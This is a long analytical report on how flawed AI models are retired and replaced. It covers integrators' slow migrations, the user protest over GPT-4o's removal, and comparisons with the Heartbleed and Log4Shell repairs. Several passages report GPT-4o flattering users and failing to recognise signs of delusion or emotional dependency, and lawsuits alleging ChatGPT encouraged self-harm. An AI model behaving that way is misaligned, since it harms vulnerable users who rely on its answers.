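Most failures were obvious, because the model returned an error and a feature stopped working. But in 14 of the 180 genuine migrations the researchers checked for this (8%), the product's code hid the failure by catching the error and displaying an apology, an empty result or demonstration data. One app for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" for everything. Another project's AI analysis had failed unnoticed for weeks.

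Programmers usually write this kind of code to keep a product running when something goes wrong. After a shutdown, it can replace a model that was wrong once in 10,000 calls with a fixed answer that is wrong most of the time.

A backup model can fail in the same way. In *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working* (June 2026), a developer described software that read scanned documents. When its main model failed, the software switched to Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which Google had shut down 17 days earlier. Integrators need to check the retirement dates of their backup models too, since they may not call those models until the main one fails.

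### Staying with a version that still works

Kim's study covers models with scheduled shutdowns. When a model has a flaw but no shutdown date, the integrator's product keeps working for almost everyone, and switching models might break it. Integrators who put off a change until their product fails seem unlikely to hurry over one bad answer in 10,000. But a warning that a model gives wrong drug doses might persuade an integrator who ignores a routine retirement notice. Kim's data can't show how integrators respond to known flaws, because none of the retirements resulted from one.

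The 82% also leaves out integrators who had already moved to a better model, because Kim excluded commits from more than 30 days before the announcement. Suppose 1,000 projects use a model, 700 leave before that cutoff, 54 leave during the notice period and 246 leave after the shutdown. Kim's method would give a late share of 82%, although only about a quarter of the projects were still using the model at the end. The figure therefore can't substitute for sₜ in the exposure formula.

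Other gaps push the estimate the other way. It leaves out abandoned projects that never changed the model's name, and projects whose programmers described the change in other words. Public projects may also not behave like commercial ones, where a customer's contract or a monitoring system might force an earlier move. The late share was 80% to 82% whether a project had no stars (GitHub's sign of approval) or more than 100, so popularity made no visible difference. But stars measure interest, and a popular code library may make no API calls itself.

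Many late changes weren't emergencies. The study's abstract describes the 82% as coming after the application had started failing, but the two researchers classed only 40% of genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product. Another 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% were tidying. Emergency repairs thus made up about a third of all genuine migrations.

Some models also stay available after their official shutdown dates. One developer in the *Deprecation notice* thread noted that OpenAI's `codex-mini-latest` still worked on January 20, 2026, four days after its listed shutdown, and later corrected the shutdown date to February 12. An integrator who used it between the two shutdown dates would count as late in a study like Kim's despite having had no failures.

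Both researchers named a pinned snapshot as the cause of a breakdown in only six of the 118 genuine migrations on which they agreed, though Kim treats this as a minimum because they often disagreed on the question. This count is weak evidence of how pinning affects exposure to flaws, because an alias can disappear along with its last snapshot, so a shutdown may break pinned and unpinned products alike. Pinning keeps a product on the flawed version for longer before the shutdown, and Kim's commits don't record how many bad answers the product gave in that time.

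### The work of changing models

Most projects needed only a small change. In 94% of migrations, programmers had to edit the source code, which Kim takes as a sign that they had written the model's name directly into it. In 26%, they had to change the name in three or more files. The work grew quickly with the complexity of the application.

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) | Late |
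|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agent with tools | 13% | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Retrieves documents | 8% | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Fine-tuned applications take the most work to migrate because a new base model makes the old fine-tuning useless. But the simplest applications were late slightly more often than any other kind, so difficulty can't be the main reason for delay. A small number of projects already sent their calls through a gateway or similar layer, which should make it easier to change models, but 70% of their migrations were still late.

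A developer can rename a model with six new lines without knowing whether the product still works. Only 4.5% of all matched commits mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, and 11% added a line that checked the result. Most of these projects seem to have replaced the model without measuring what changed. This is risky because Xu and Wu found failures on individual tasks when average scores rose.

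Companies that do check can face weeks of work. Kim cites *Prompt migration* (2025), in which Tripathi and colleagues describe how the company Tursio had to move a product off GPT-4-32k with a year's notice and then off GPT-4.5-preview with three months' notice, reworking the prompts each time. *PromptBridge* (2025), which Kim also cites, found that a prompt written for one model can be much less accurate on another until somebody optimises it again. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for choosing a replacement and adapting the prompts to it. Kim says these papers show that migration is difficult but not how often or how late it happens. His own study addresses frequency and timing but doesn't measure the difficulty, because it counts lines of code and not hours of testing.

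Sometimes no suitable replacement exists. The forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* describes a developer who had to keep a family wellness app's data processing in Canada. Google had announced that Gemini 2.5 Flash would leave normal service in October 2026, but the recommended replacements ran only in the United States, in Europe or on a worldwide service. Google Cloud brought Gemini 3.8 Flash to Canada on November 9, about three weeks after the deadline in the developer's email.

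In other cases the newer version has a worse flaw. In the *Deprecation notice* thread, developers asked OpenAI to keep a speech model from March 2025 because, they said, the December snapshot didn't follow instructions properly. OpenAI had planned to shut down the March version in July 2026, but by November its shutdown date was January 6, 2027. Integrators like these keep the older version by choice, because they have compared two flawed versions and found that it does less harm to their product.

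The work of switching models can also fall to people who have never written code. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make told customers of its automation service that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they selected another model. A small business that built such a workflow a year earlier to sort its emails might have nobody who remembers how it was set up.

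### Longer notice and longer exposure

Kim recommends longer notice, arguing that it would give customers weeks of extra service and cost providers little. Only 8% of the migrations that named a new model went to a different company. This is a good argument for ordinary retirements, but when a version is flawed, longer notice also gives the flaw more time to do harm.

The most favourable case in Kim's data is the Assistants API, where about 13% of migrations came after the shutdown, following a year's notice. If calls to a flawed model fell steadily from 100% to 13% over 365 days, starting from the example's 1,000 flawed answers a day, the model would produce about 206,000 flawed answers before the shutdown. If the provider gave 60 days' notice and nobody moved before the shutdown, it would produce 60,000.

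The shorter period prevents 146,000 flawed answers but breaks more products. If those additional products make 10% of the calls and each takes 30 days to repair, 30 million requests would fail, about 200 for every flawed answer prevented. A wrong dose could easily do more harm than 200 error messages, particularly if the patient can ask a pharmacist instead, but an odd habit of mentioning goblins could not. The balance also depends on the product, because a failed request is dangerous if a hospital relies on the answer.

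OpenAI and Microsoft have both reserved the right to retire a model early, OpenAI for safety or compliance concerns and Microsoft for compliance or security issues. Neither policy sets a threshold for how harmful a flaw must be or a minimum notice period for such cases. An integrator who plans around six months' notice may therefore have far less time when a model is dangerous.

Providers could shorten the exposure with less disruption by making it easier to switch versions. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna, which is two generations newer, so integrators have to retest almost everything. A corrected snapshot of the same model should need much less testing, and a provider could reasonably ask integrators to adopt it within weeks. This costs the provider more, because it has to correct and run a model it may have hoped to retire. A partial correction could also introduce new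 flaws.

An announced interruption might also help integrators who don't read notices. The provider could refuse requests to the old version for ten minutes a week before the final date. An engineer who sees the errors could then move the product while the old version is still available as a fallback. This wouldn't help the 8% of projects whose code hides errors, or products that nobody monitors.

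The provider would have to switch abandoned products to the corrected version itself. It could redirect the flawed snapshot's name to the corrected one after a few weeks and let integrators opt out if they have tested both and prefer the old version, much as Microsoft lets its customers choose when to upgrade. Careful integrators would keep control over their products, and abandoned products would get the correction without their integrators having to do anything.

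## User resistance to retiring GPT-4o

Integrators often keep an old model because replacing it takes work. Many ChatGPT users wanted to keep GPT-4o because they preferred it, and some treated it as a friend. Their protests in August 2025 led OpenAI to reverse the model's retirement within a day, and GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months.

### Removed, restored and removed again

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, points out that consumers got no advance notice. As soon as an account received GPT-5, GPT-4o disappeared from it and old conversations opened in the new model. One aim of the change was to spare users from choosing among many models. According to Wu, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

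The next day, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to support it. By August 12 all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that newer models had the warmth and personality settings users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number may be higher, since ChatGPT already had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users could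 not, as APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* notes.

Some accounts wrongly say that API access to GPT-4o also ended in February. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) makes this mistake, although its table of models lists GPT-4o as still available through the API. A VentureBeat headline about OpenAI "ending API access" to GPT-4o may have contributed, although the article explains that other versions would remain. OpenAI's January announcement said the API was not changing, and its *Deprecations* page shows that the only general GPT-4o chat model removed from the API in February was the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`.

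| Way of using GPT-4o | End of access |
|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT account | August 2025 |
| Paid ChatGPT account | August 7, 2025; restored within days; ended February 13, 2026 |
| Custom GPTs (tailored chatbots) in business, enterprise and education accounts | April 3, 2026 |
| API, through `chatgpt-4o-latest` | February 17, 2026 |
| API, through dated snapshots | Continued after February 2026 |

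The April date comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Work, friendship and the loss of choice

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first protest through 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o, made by 381 accounts from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work and 27% described emotional attachment, with 6% describing both. More than half fit none of the study's ten categories. One user with a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Another had named the chatbot Rui and felt that without GPT-4o it was no longer Rui.

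Lai also examined whether losing the choice of model turned personal complaints into demands about rights. Software searched the posts for words about losing a choice and for words about rights, consent or having a say. Rights language appeared in 31% of the 72 posts that explicitly described losing a choice, compared with 15% of the rest. Both groups expressed grief or friendship about equally often. But the difference comes from 31 posts with words such as "forced", 16 of which used rights language. Lai also formed the hypothesis by reading the same posts, so it needs testing on new data.

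Wu followed the protest for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the style and quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

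In 46% of the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, users asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. Users asked for access to the model in 42% of these posts, and for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1%. Small differences between these percentages mean little because Wu has so far checked only how posts were sorted by users' reasons, not by their demands, and that check used 200 posts and one human reader.

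Attachment also varied by language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts on August 8 and 9, 2025, mostly from X, and found attachment in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. Naito attributes the difference to Japanese culture's greater emphasis on relationships, but the study didn't test that explanation. English speakers may have been just as attached, but they posted more jokes and memes, which are harder to classify.

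All three studies examined people who chose to post, some of them many times, so the findings can't show how common these feelings were among GPT-4o's users.

### Testing whether empathy declined

Many protesters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. A clinical psychologist wrote ten user messages for each. The researchers ran every conversation five times on each of three OpenAI models and had an AI system score all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

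| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in the other two rows were not. In a conversation where a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognising the crisis in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice it should have left to a professional. When the user described panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

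This doesn't prove the protesters wrong. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and paying users were comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 and later with GPT-5.2. The GPT-4o in the API may also have differed from the later version in ChatGPT. The scoring system belongs to Michael Keeman's company, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human experts. All three models scored close to the maximum for empathy, so any difference between them would have been hard to detect.

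Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, and that users remembered the best ones. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's, and the study involved no human users. The results on recognising a crisis matter more for safety, and suggest that some people were fighting to keep a model more likely to miss signs of danger.

### The argument over a quick retirement

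Users who object to the retirement point partly to OpenAI's promises. OpenAI promised "plenty of notice" but gave fifteen days, although it normally promises API customers at least six months for a generally available model. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) calls the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". Its Chinese version, *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發* (2026), demands restored access, publication of the model's text-only weights and a signed public apology. In the forum post *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, a paying user says OpenAI assured them in writing in June 2025 that GPT-4o would remain available after GPT-5. A petition to keep the model gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o, Leaving Users Mourning Their AI Companions*.

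Retiring a model suddenly can also hurt people. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend because they were losing support they relied on. Johnson added that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills. A successor that performs better on average may still serve these users less well.

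Critics reply that the attachment is part of the harm. Three days before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that Willison quotes that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes an investigation that found dozens of conversations in which ChatGPT made delusional claims to people who seemed to believe them. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, but later apologised for the wording. In VentureBeat's account of this view, training had rewarded answers that people liked, so users grew fond of the model, used it more and then campaigned to keep it.

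People also protest when they lose something that was good for them, so the campaign alone can't show that GPT-4o was harmful. The evidence is better for Naito's related argument that attachment makes safety updates politically or commercially difficult. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model even when the user had selected GPT-4o. Users objected to this too, although GPT-4o remained available for other conversations. In Wu's data, 21% of the posts containing a demand opposed such rerouting or other restrictions on the model's behaviour.

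The movement objected partly to the secrecy. It wanted an apology for rerouting without notice or consent, much as Anthropic's customers objected to the hidden restrictions in Fable 5. But even an announced switch won't satisfy someone who wants GPT-4o to answer the same conversations that the safeguard sends to another model.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Several lawsuits allege much more serious harm. In one, a man with bipolar disorder is suing OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). The coverage lists GPT-4o among its subjects.

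Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents people suing OpenAI, announced three more cases on October 16, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another case, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept their daughter alive. She died in 2026, so the conversations may have involved a model other than GPT-4o.

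These claims are still allegations. To link such a case to a flaw in GPT-4o, a court would need to know which model produced the replies, and ChatGPT's automatic switching makes that harder to establish. It would also have to decide whether the replies contributed to the harm. Keeman and Keeman's test can't resolve either question because it used invented conversations and measured replies without tracking what happened to people afterwards.

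### Another 190 days

The final removal came 190 days after the first. If 100,000 people had each received 20 replies a day over that period, GPT-4o would have produced 380 million replies. If one reply in 100,000 had failed somebody in a crisis, there would have been 3,800 failures. The users who remained were probably the most attached, so the risk may not have fallen as fast as the number of users.

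Attachment explains only some of the delay, since OpenAI said subscribers also needed more time to move creative work to another model. The company did not present either retirement as a fix for a dangerous flaw, so the episode doesn't show whether it would have yielded to users if it had presented them that way. It withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days, but users had barely had time to get used to that version, and they got a familiar one back.

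Naito recommends gradual changes, clear retirement dates and a short period in which both models are available. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. A longer overlap, like longer notice in the API, would prolong the harm from a flawed model. A provider could limit this harm by closing the old model to new users and applying stricter safeguards to it, but users might resist even that, as they did when they protested rerouting.

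### Rebuilding GPT-4o through the API

The day after GPT-5's launch, Willison predicted that some ChatGPT users would move to other chat services that still offered GPT-4o through the API. By February 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez found that some were setting up their own versions at home. The weights stayed on OpenAI's servers, so these users were rebuilding only the product around the model. A simple version needs only a chat program, an API key and a file of instructions and personal details sent with each message.

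VentureBeat listed GPT-4o's API prices as $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, someone who sends 50 messages a day, each with 5,000 tokens of instructions and history, and gets 300-token replies would pay about $23 a month, or less with the discount for repeated text.

People who can't program can buy a ready-made version. gpt4oll, a web app built on OpenAI's API, offers GPT-4o with saved conversations, web search and file analysis. It costs $4 a month for customers who use their own API key and pay OpenAI separately, and its top plan costs $28. The page doesn't list the number of users. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives of any kind, including the API, so rebuilding was probably uncommon.

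Many fans considered the API versions of GPT-4o inferior to the one they had lost in ChatGPT. The closest match had been `chatgpt-4o-latest`. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a developer asked OpenAI to keep that alias, and another forum member replied that three dated GPT-4o snapshots were still available. All three are from 2024, so they lack the changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's version in 2025.

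Rebuilt versions may also lack some of ChatGPT's protections. ChatGPT reroutes sensitive conversations and estimates whether a user is under 18, but the maker of another chat service would have to add its own safeguards. Retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT could therefore have moved some of its most attached users to a less protected product.

OpenAI can still stop these services because every reply comes from its servers. The services will lose the model when OpenAI shuts down the last snapshots, planned for January 2027, unless it agrees to provide dedicated capacity. If OpenAI had published the weights, as the movement demanded, users could have kept GPT-4o running, flaws included, for as long as they liked.

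## What Heartbleed and Log4Shell show about slow repair

A provider can retire a hosted model on a date it chooses, but developers of ordinary software usually can't retire old versions because users run their own copies. Vulnerable versions of two open-source libraries stayed in use for years after their developers fixed the security flaws known as Heartbleed (2014) and Log4Shell (2021). Outside researchers have been able to track these repairs far more closely than moves away from flawed models, so the two cases help show which causes of delay also apply to models.

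### Heartbleed: a quick patch and an unfinished repair

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts connections between computers. In 2014, popular web servers such as Apache and Nginx relied on it, as did many mail servers, printers, firewalls and security cameras. One of its features, the heartbeat, lets a computer check that the other machine is still connected. The computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other machine sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send a tiny message, state a length of about 64,000 bytes and get back whatever was next to the message in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the private key a website uses to prove its identity.

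OpenSSL published a corrected version on April 7, 2014, two years after releasing the faulty code. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites had been vulnerable. The 100 most popular sites were all safe within 48 hours. Across the top million, the vulnerable share of encrypted sites fell from 11.5% on April 9 to 3.1% on June 4. Most of that decline came in the first two weeks, and the share barely changed after April 26.

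The remaining machines took years to patch. *Roughly 200,000 Devices still affected by the Heartbleed vulnerability* (Paganini, 2017) gives counts from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Shodan found 238,000 vulnerable services in November 2015 and still about 200,000 in January 2017.

Installing the new version stopped the leak, but attackers could still use any private key they had already copied. Website operators also had to create a new key, get a new certificate (the digital document that links the key to the site) and revoke the old one. Durumeric and colleagues followed the sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement. Within a month, 73% of the vulnerable servers had the corrected software, but only 10% of the sites had a new certificate. Of the sites that replaced their certificate, only 19% revoked the old one, and 14% reused the same private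 key, which made the replacement pointless. These figures describe the slower operators, since the most careful ones had probably finished every step before the first scan.

Uncertainty may explain why operators neglected to replace certificates after Heartbleed. Durumeric and colleagues found that operators patched Heartbleed faster than a 2008 bug in Debian, a version of Linux, but replaced certificates more slowly. The Debian bug had made private keys easy to guess, so operators knew that their keys were unsafe, whereas after Heartbleed nobody could be sure that a particular key had leaked. An integrator that has stopped using a flawed model is in a similar position with the answers it stored from that model. Some of them are probably wrong, but it doesn't know which, and the product works.

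### Log4Shell: five years of vulnerable downloads

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to keep a log, a record of what happens while they run. In 2013, its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let log messages contain instructions to look up information elsewhere. An attacker could type such an instruction into a field that the program logged, such as a username. Log4j might then contact the attacker's server, download code and run it. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), programmers had built Log4j into thousands of software packages because it was free, simple and effective.

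An engineer at Alibaba reported the Log4Shell flaw privately on November 24, 2021. The maintainers worked on the fix in public, as open-source projects often do, and by December 9 people were discussing the flaw online. The maintainers released the fix the next day, after attacks had begun.

Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, has counted vulnerable downloads ever since.

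| Period | Share of Log4j downloads with the flaw |
|---|---|
| At disclosure, December 2021 | Over 99% |
| One month later | 43% |
| One year later | Up to 30% |
| 2025 | About 13% |
| 2026 | Nearly 12% |

The first and last figures come from Woollacott's *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (2026). The most recent share is 10.3%, or 2.49 million of almost 24.3 million downloads. The figures in between come from IT Pro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*, DFRLab's *Driving Software Recalls* (2023) and Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*. The share more than halved in the first month, but since then each halving has taken more than two years.

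Download counts are a poor measure of how many systems are at risk. A company that rebuilds its program every night may download the same old version 365 times a year, while a forgotten server that received it in 2020 adds nothing to the count. The figures do show that programmers are still putting versions with a well-known flaw into new builds. Sonatype later counted 42 million downloads of such versions for 2025.

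Attackers still look for Log4Shell. A Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов*, describes a campaign that the security company Hunt.io traced from May to September 2026. The attacker exploited the flaw through a username field to run commands on at least two servers linked to Ukraine's state data exchange. One held 6.8 million documents, though Hunt.io found no sign of mass copying. The Cyber Safety Review Board had warned in 2022 that vulnerable copies of Log4j might remain in systems for "a decade or longer".

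### Dependencies inside dependencies

Most of the packages with the flaw used Log4j indirectly, through one or more other packages. Google (2021) found more than 17,000 packages on Maven Central with the flaw, about 4% of the total. In an earlier count, which also included a related component that turned out to be safe, the code counted as faulty was more than one level down in over 80% of packages. It was five levels down in most packages and nine in a few.

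A correction has to move up those levels one at a time. If each of five maintainers takes two weeks to release an update after the package below is fixed, the top package gets the correction after ten weeks. If one of them has abandoned their project, the packages above it may go without the correction indefinitely.

Java's conventions slow the spread of fixes. A Java package usually names one exact version of each package it needs, so somebody has to edit that number before the package can get a fix. Programmers who use npm, a similar store for JavaScript, often accept a range of versions, and their next build picks up the newest one that fits. These habits resemble pinning a model snapshot and following an alias, respectively. Google notes that automatic updates can bring in new problems along with the fixes, a drawback that aliases share.

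Repairs to hosted models often don't have to pass through dependent software one level at a time. Every program that uses Log4j contains a copy of it, but every request to a hosted model goes to the company that runs it, so a repair on that company's servers reaches products at every level at once. Only a correction released as a new snapshot has to be adopted level by level.

If Java programmers specify a version of Log4j in their own program, it normally overrides the versions specified by the program's components, so they don't have to wait for the components' maintainers to update them. But a business can't change the model inside a product it buys unless the vendor offers a setting for it.

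### Finding the affected systems

Log4j's maintainers had no list of the people who used it, and many organisations didn't know which of their own systems contained it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks from the flaw, more than 16 years of full-time work for one person. The Cyber Safety Review Board consulted some organisations that already had software bills of materials, which list a program's components, but none had used them to find Log4j. The lists often described components inconsistently or left out their versions.

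A provider can see which accounts call a flawed snapshot, and evidence from Heartbleed suggests that contacting them would help. Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues began notifying the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, in an experiment covering about 150,000 machines. They sent the warnings in two waves so that they could compare operators who had been warned with those who hadn't yet. The warnings increased patching by 47%. A provider could reach its customers more easily because it has their billing addresses, while the researchers had to work out from the outside whom to contact.

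It also helps to know who the largest users are. Ten networks, most run by web hosting or cloud companies, held more than half of the servers vulnerable to Heartbleed but only 8.6% of all encrypted web servers. When a few of the hosting companies patched on April 22 and 23, the vulnerable share of encrypted web servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. A provider could find the gateway or software vendor that sends the most calls to a flawed snapshot and help it migrate first.

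Outsiders have a much harder time tracking repairs to models than they did with Heartbleed. Researchers could test any public web server for Heartbleed without breaking into it, so they could publish daily counts of vulnerable servers. No similar scan can reliably show which model snapshot a chatbot uses, so the provider's own figures are usually the only measure of a repair's progress.

### Waiting for vendors, and machines nobody looks after

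The owner of a security camera can't replace the OpenSSL inside it without an update from the manufacturer. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 kinds of vulnerable device and software package, and some makers of such products, including Cisco and Juniper, learned of Heartbleed only when everyone else did. The same problem arose in November 2026 with a new flaw in Java software. Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, reports that attackers were trying to exploit it while Cisco, Red Hat and others were still working on fixes, though nobody had confirmed a successful attack.

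Some organisations filtered suspicious traffic, deleted the file that contained the flawed feature or disconnected machines while they waited for their vendors to fix Log4j. Customers of a platform that chooses the model for them can also limit the damage, but they can't switch to a better model themselves, so vendors can delay repairs to models much as they can delay repairs to libraries.

Abandoned systems can stay vulnerable for years. CERT.at (2017), Austria's computer emergency team, examined the country's web domains that were still open to Heartbleed almost three years after the flaw was disclosed. One server held 809 unused domains, about half the total, and another held 480 that only displayed a for-sale notice. Nobody had much reason to repair these servers, and OpenSSL's developers could not do it themselves.

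A provider can at least stop an abandoned product from using a flawed model by redirecting its requests or shutting the snapshot down, but old library versions often stay available indefinitely. In *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, He and Xiao (2026) ran test programs on successive old releases of 33 libraries, which other researchers can repeat for as long as the releases exist. However, they drafted those programs with the GPT-4o snapshot of August 6, 2024, and nobody will be able to repeat that step through OpenAI's ordinary API after January 14, 2027.

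### Fear of breaking something

The Cyber Safety Review Board calls installing the Log4j correction "itself a risk decision", because an upgrade could disrupt a working system. Organisations often had to take that risk more than once, since researchers kept finding further flaws and the maintainers released four corrected versions between December 10 and December 28, 2021. A cautious company might have tested each one.

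Missing fixes explain very little of the delay since then. According to Sonatype, a safer version already existed for about 95% of the vulnerable components that programmers downloaded, and only about 0.5% had no fix at all. Sonatype blames components that nobody revisits once a program works, unclear responsibility for indirect dependencies, security tools that list many flaws without naming the version to install, and employers who reward new features more than maintenance. It sells tools for this problem, so it has an interest in describing it as widespread, but its data aren't the only evidence. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* reports that 87% of organisations have at least one exploitable vulnerability in the services they run, though Datadog also sells security software.

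Programmers can easily neglect a library's deprecation notice because their code often keeps working. He and Xiao examined 830 functions, methods and classes that library developers had deprecated in favour of a named replacement. In 68.6% of cases, a program that used the old one still ran after the notice. Sometimes it ran even after the developers had deleted the original code, because they had left the old name pointing to something else. The study tested the libraries and didn't count how many programmers ignored the notices, but its results suggest why they might. A deprecated model is similarly easy to neglect because it answers normally until it shuts down.

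Integrators have more reason to fear an upgrade than most users of Log4j had, because a new model may answer any question differently. Most of the replacements He and Xiao studied accepted the same inputs as the old code, so a programmer could often change the name and keep the rest of the line. Changing a model name is just as easy, but Xu and Wu found reliable failures on individual tasks even where the average score improved.

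Staying on an old version can also be safer. Datadog advises programmers to pin certain tools that build and release software, because an attacker who takes over such a tool can publish a malicious update that unpinned projects install automatically. As with a pinned model, the pin does harm when nobody reviews it after a fix is released.

### Checking that a repair worked

The fix for Heartbleed was a few lines of code that discard any message shorter than its stated length. Anyone could check whether a server had the fix. Durumeric and colleagues built a scanner that sent a heartbeat request that a correct server should ignore, and vulnerable servers replied. A bug made the scanner miss between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable machines, but the misses were random, so scanning twice would have reduced the chance of missing a machine to about 1%.

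If a model gives a wrong dose in one answer in 1,000, a tester would have to ask about 4,500 questions to cut the chance of missing the flaw to the same 1%.

Fixes to code can be incomplete too. Log4j's first fixed version still allowed attackers to run code in some circumstances, and the maintainers released a second fix four days later. But engineers could identify the remaining fault, give it a CVE number and name the version that removed it, while integrators seldom get such specific information about a model.

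### How much a shutdown date changes

The comparison works best for the period after a provider releases a better snapshot and before it shuts down the flawed one, when integrators are left to switch on their own. Like Log4j users, integrators may not know that a product contains the flaw, may depend on a vendor to update it, or may not want to disturb something that works. Suppose a flawed model produces 1,000 bad answers a day when the correction comes out. If its use then fell as vulnerable Log4j downloads did, to 43% after a month and 30% after a year, and the decline was smooth, it would produce about 141,000 more bad answers in that year, 86% of them after the first month. If the provider shut it down after 60 days, the total would be about 33,000.

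The decline could be slower for a model. Log4Shell had the highest possible severity score and made headlines around the world, while an ordinary model flaw might get one line in a changelog. It could also be faster if the largest customers move first, as the most popular websites did with Heartbleed.

The evidence shows less damage from Log4Shell than the years of vulnerable downloads might suggest. By July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board had found no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and less exploitation in general than many experts had predicted, though it warned that many organisations kept no record of attacks. A server with Log4Shell does no harm until an attacker finds it, and a jailbreak also needs somebody to use it. But a model that gives wrong doses can harm people in ordinary use, so even a small product that stays on the old snapshot adds to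 the damage.

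## Switching a model off at once, and copies that cannot be switched off

A provider can stop serving a model to everyone within hours, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it. Log4j's maintainers could not do this because copies of their software ran on other people's machines. Withdrawing a model immediately stops exposure to its flaws, but it also breaks products that depend on the model, and it works only if the provider runs every copy.

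### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. At 5:21pm Eastern time on June 12, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

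In a post about Anthropic's statement, Willison published the log of a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57pm, but at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, the API returned an error. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its programming assistant, the same day.

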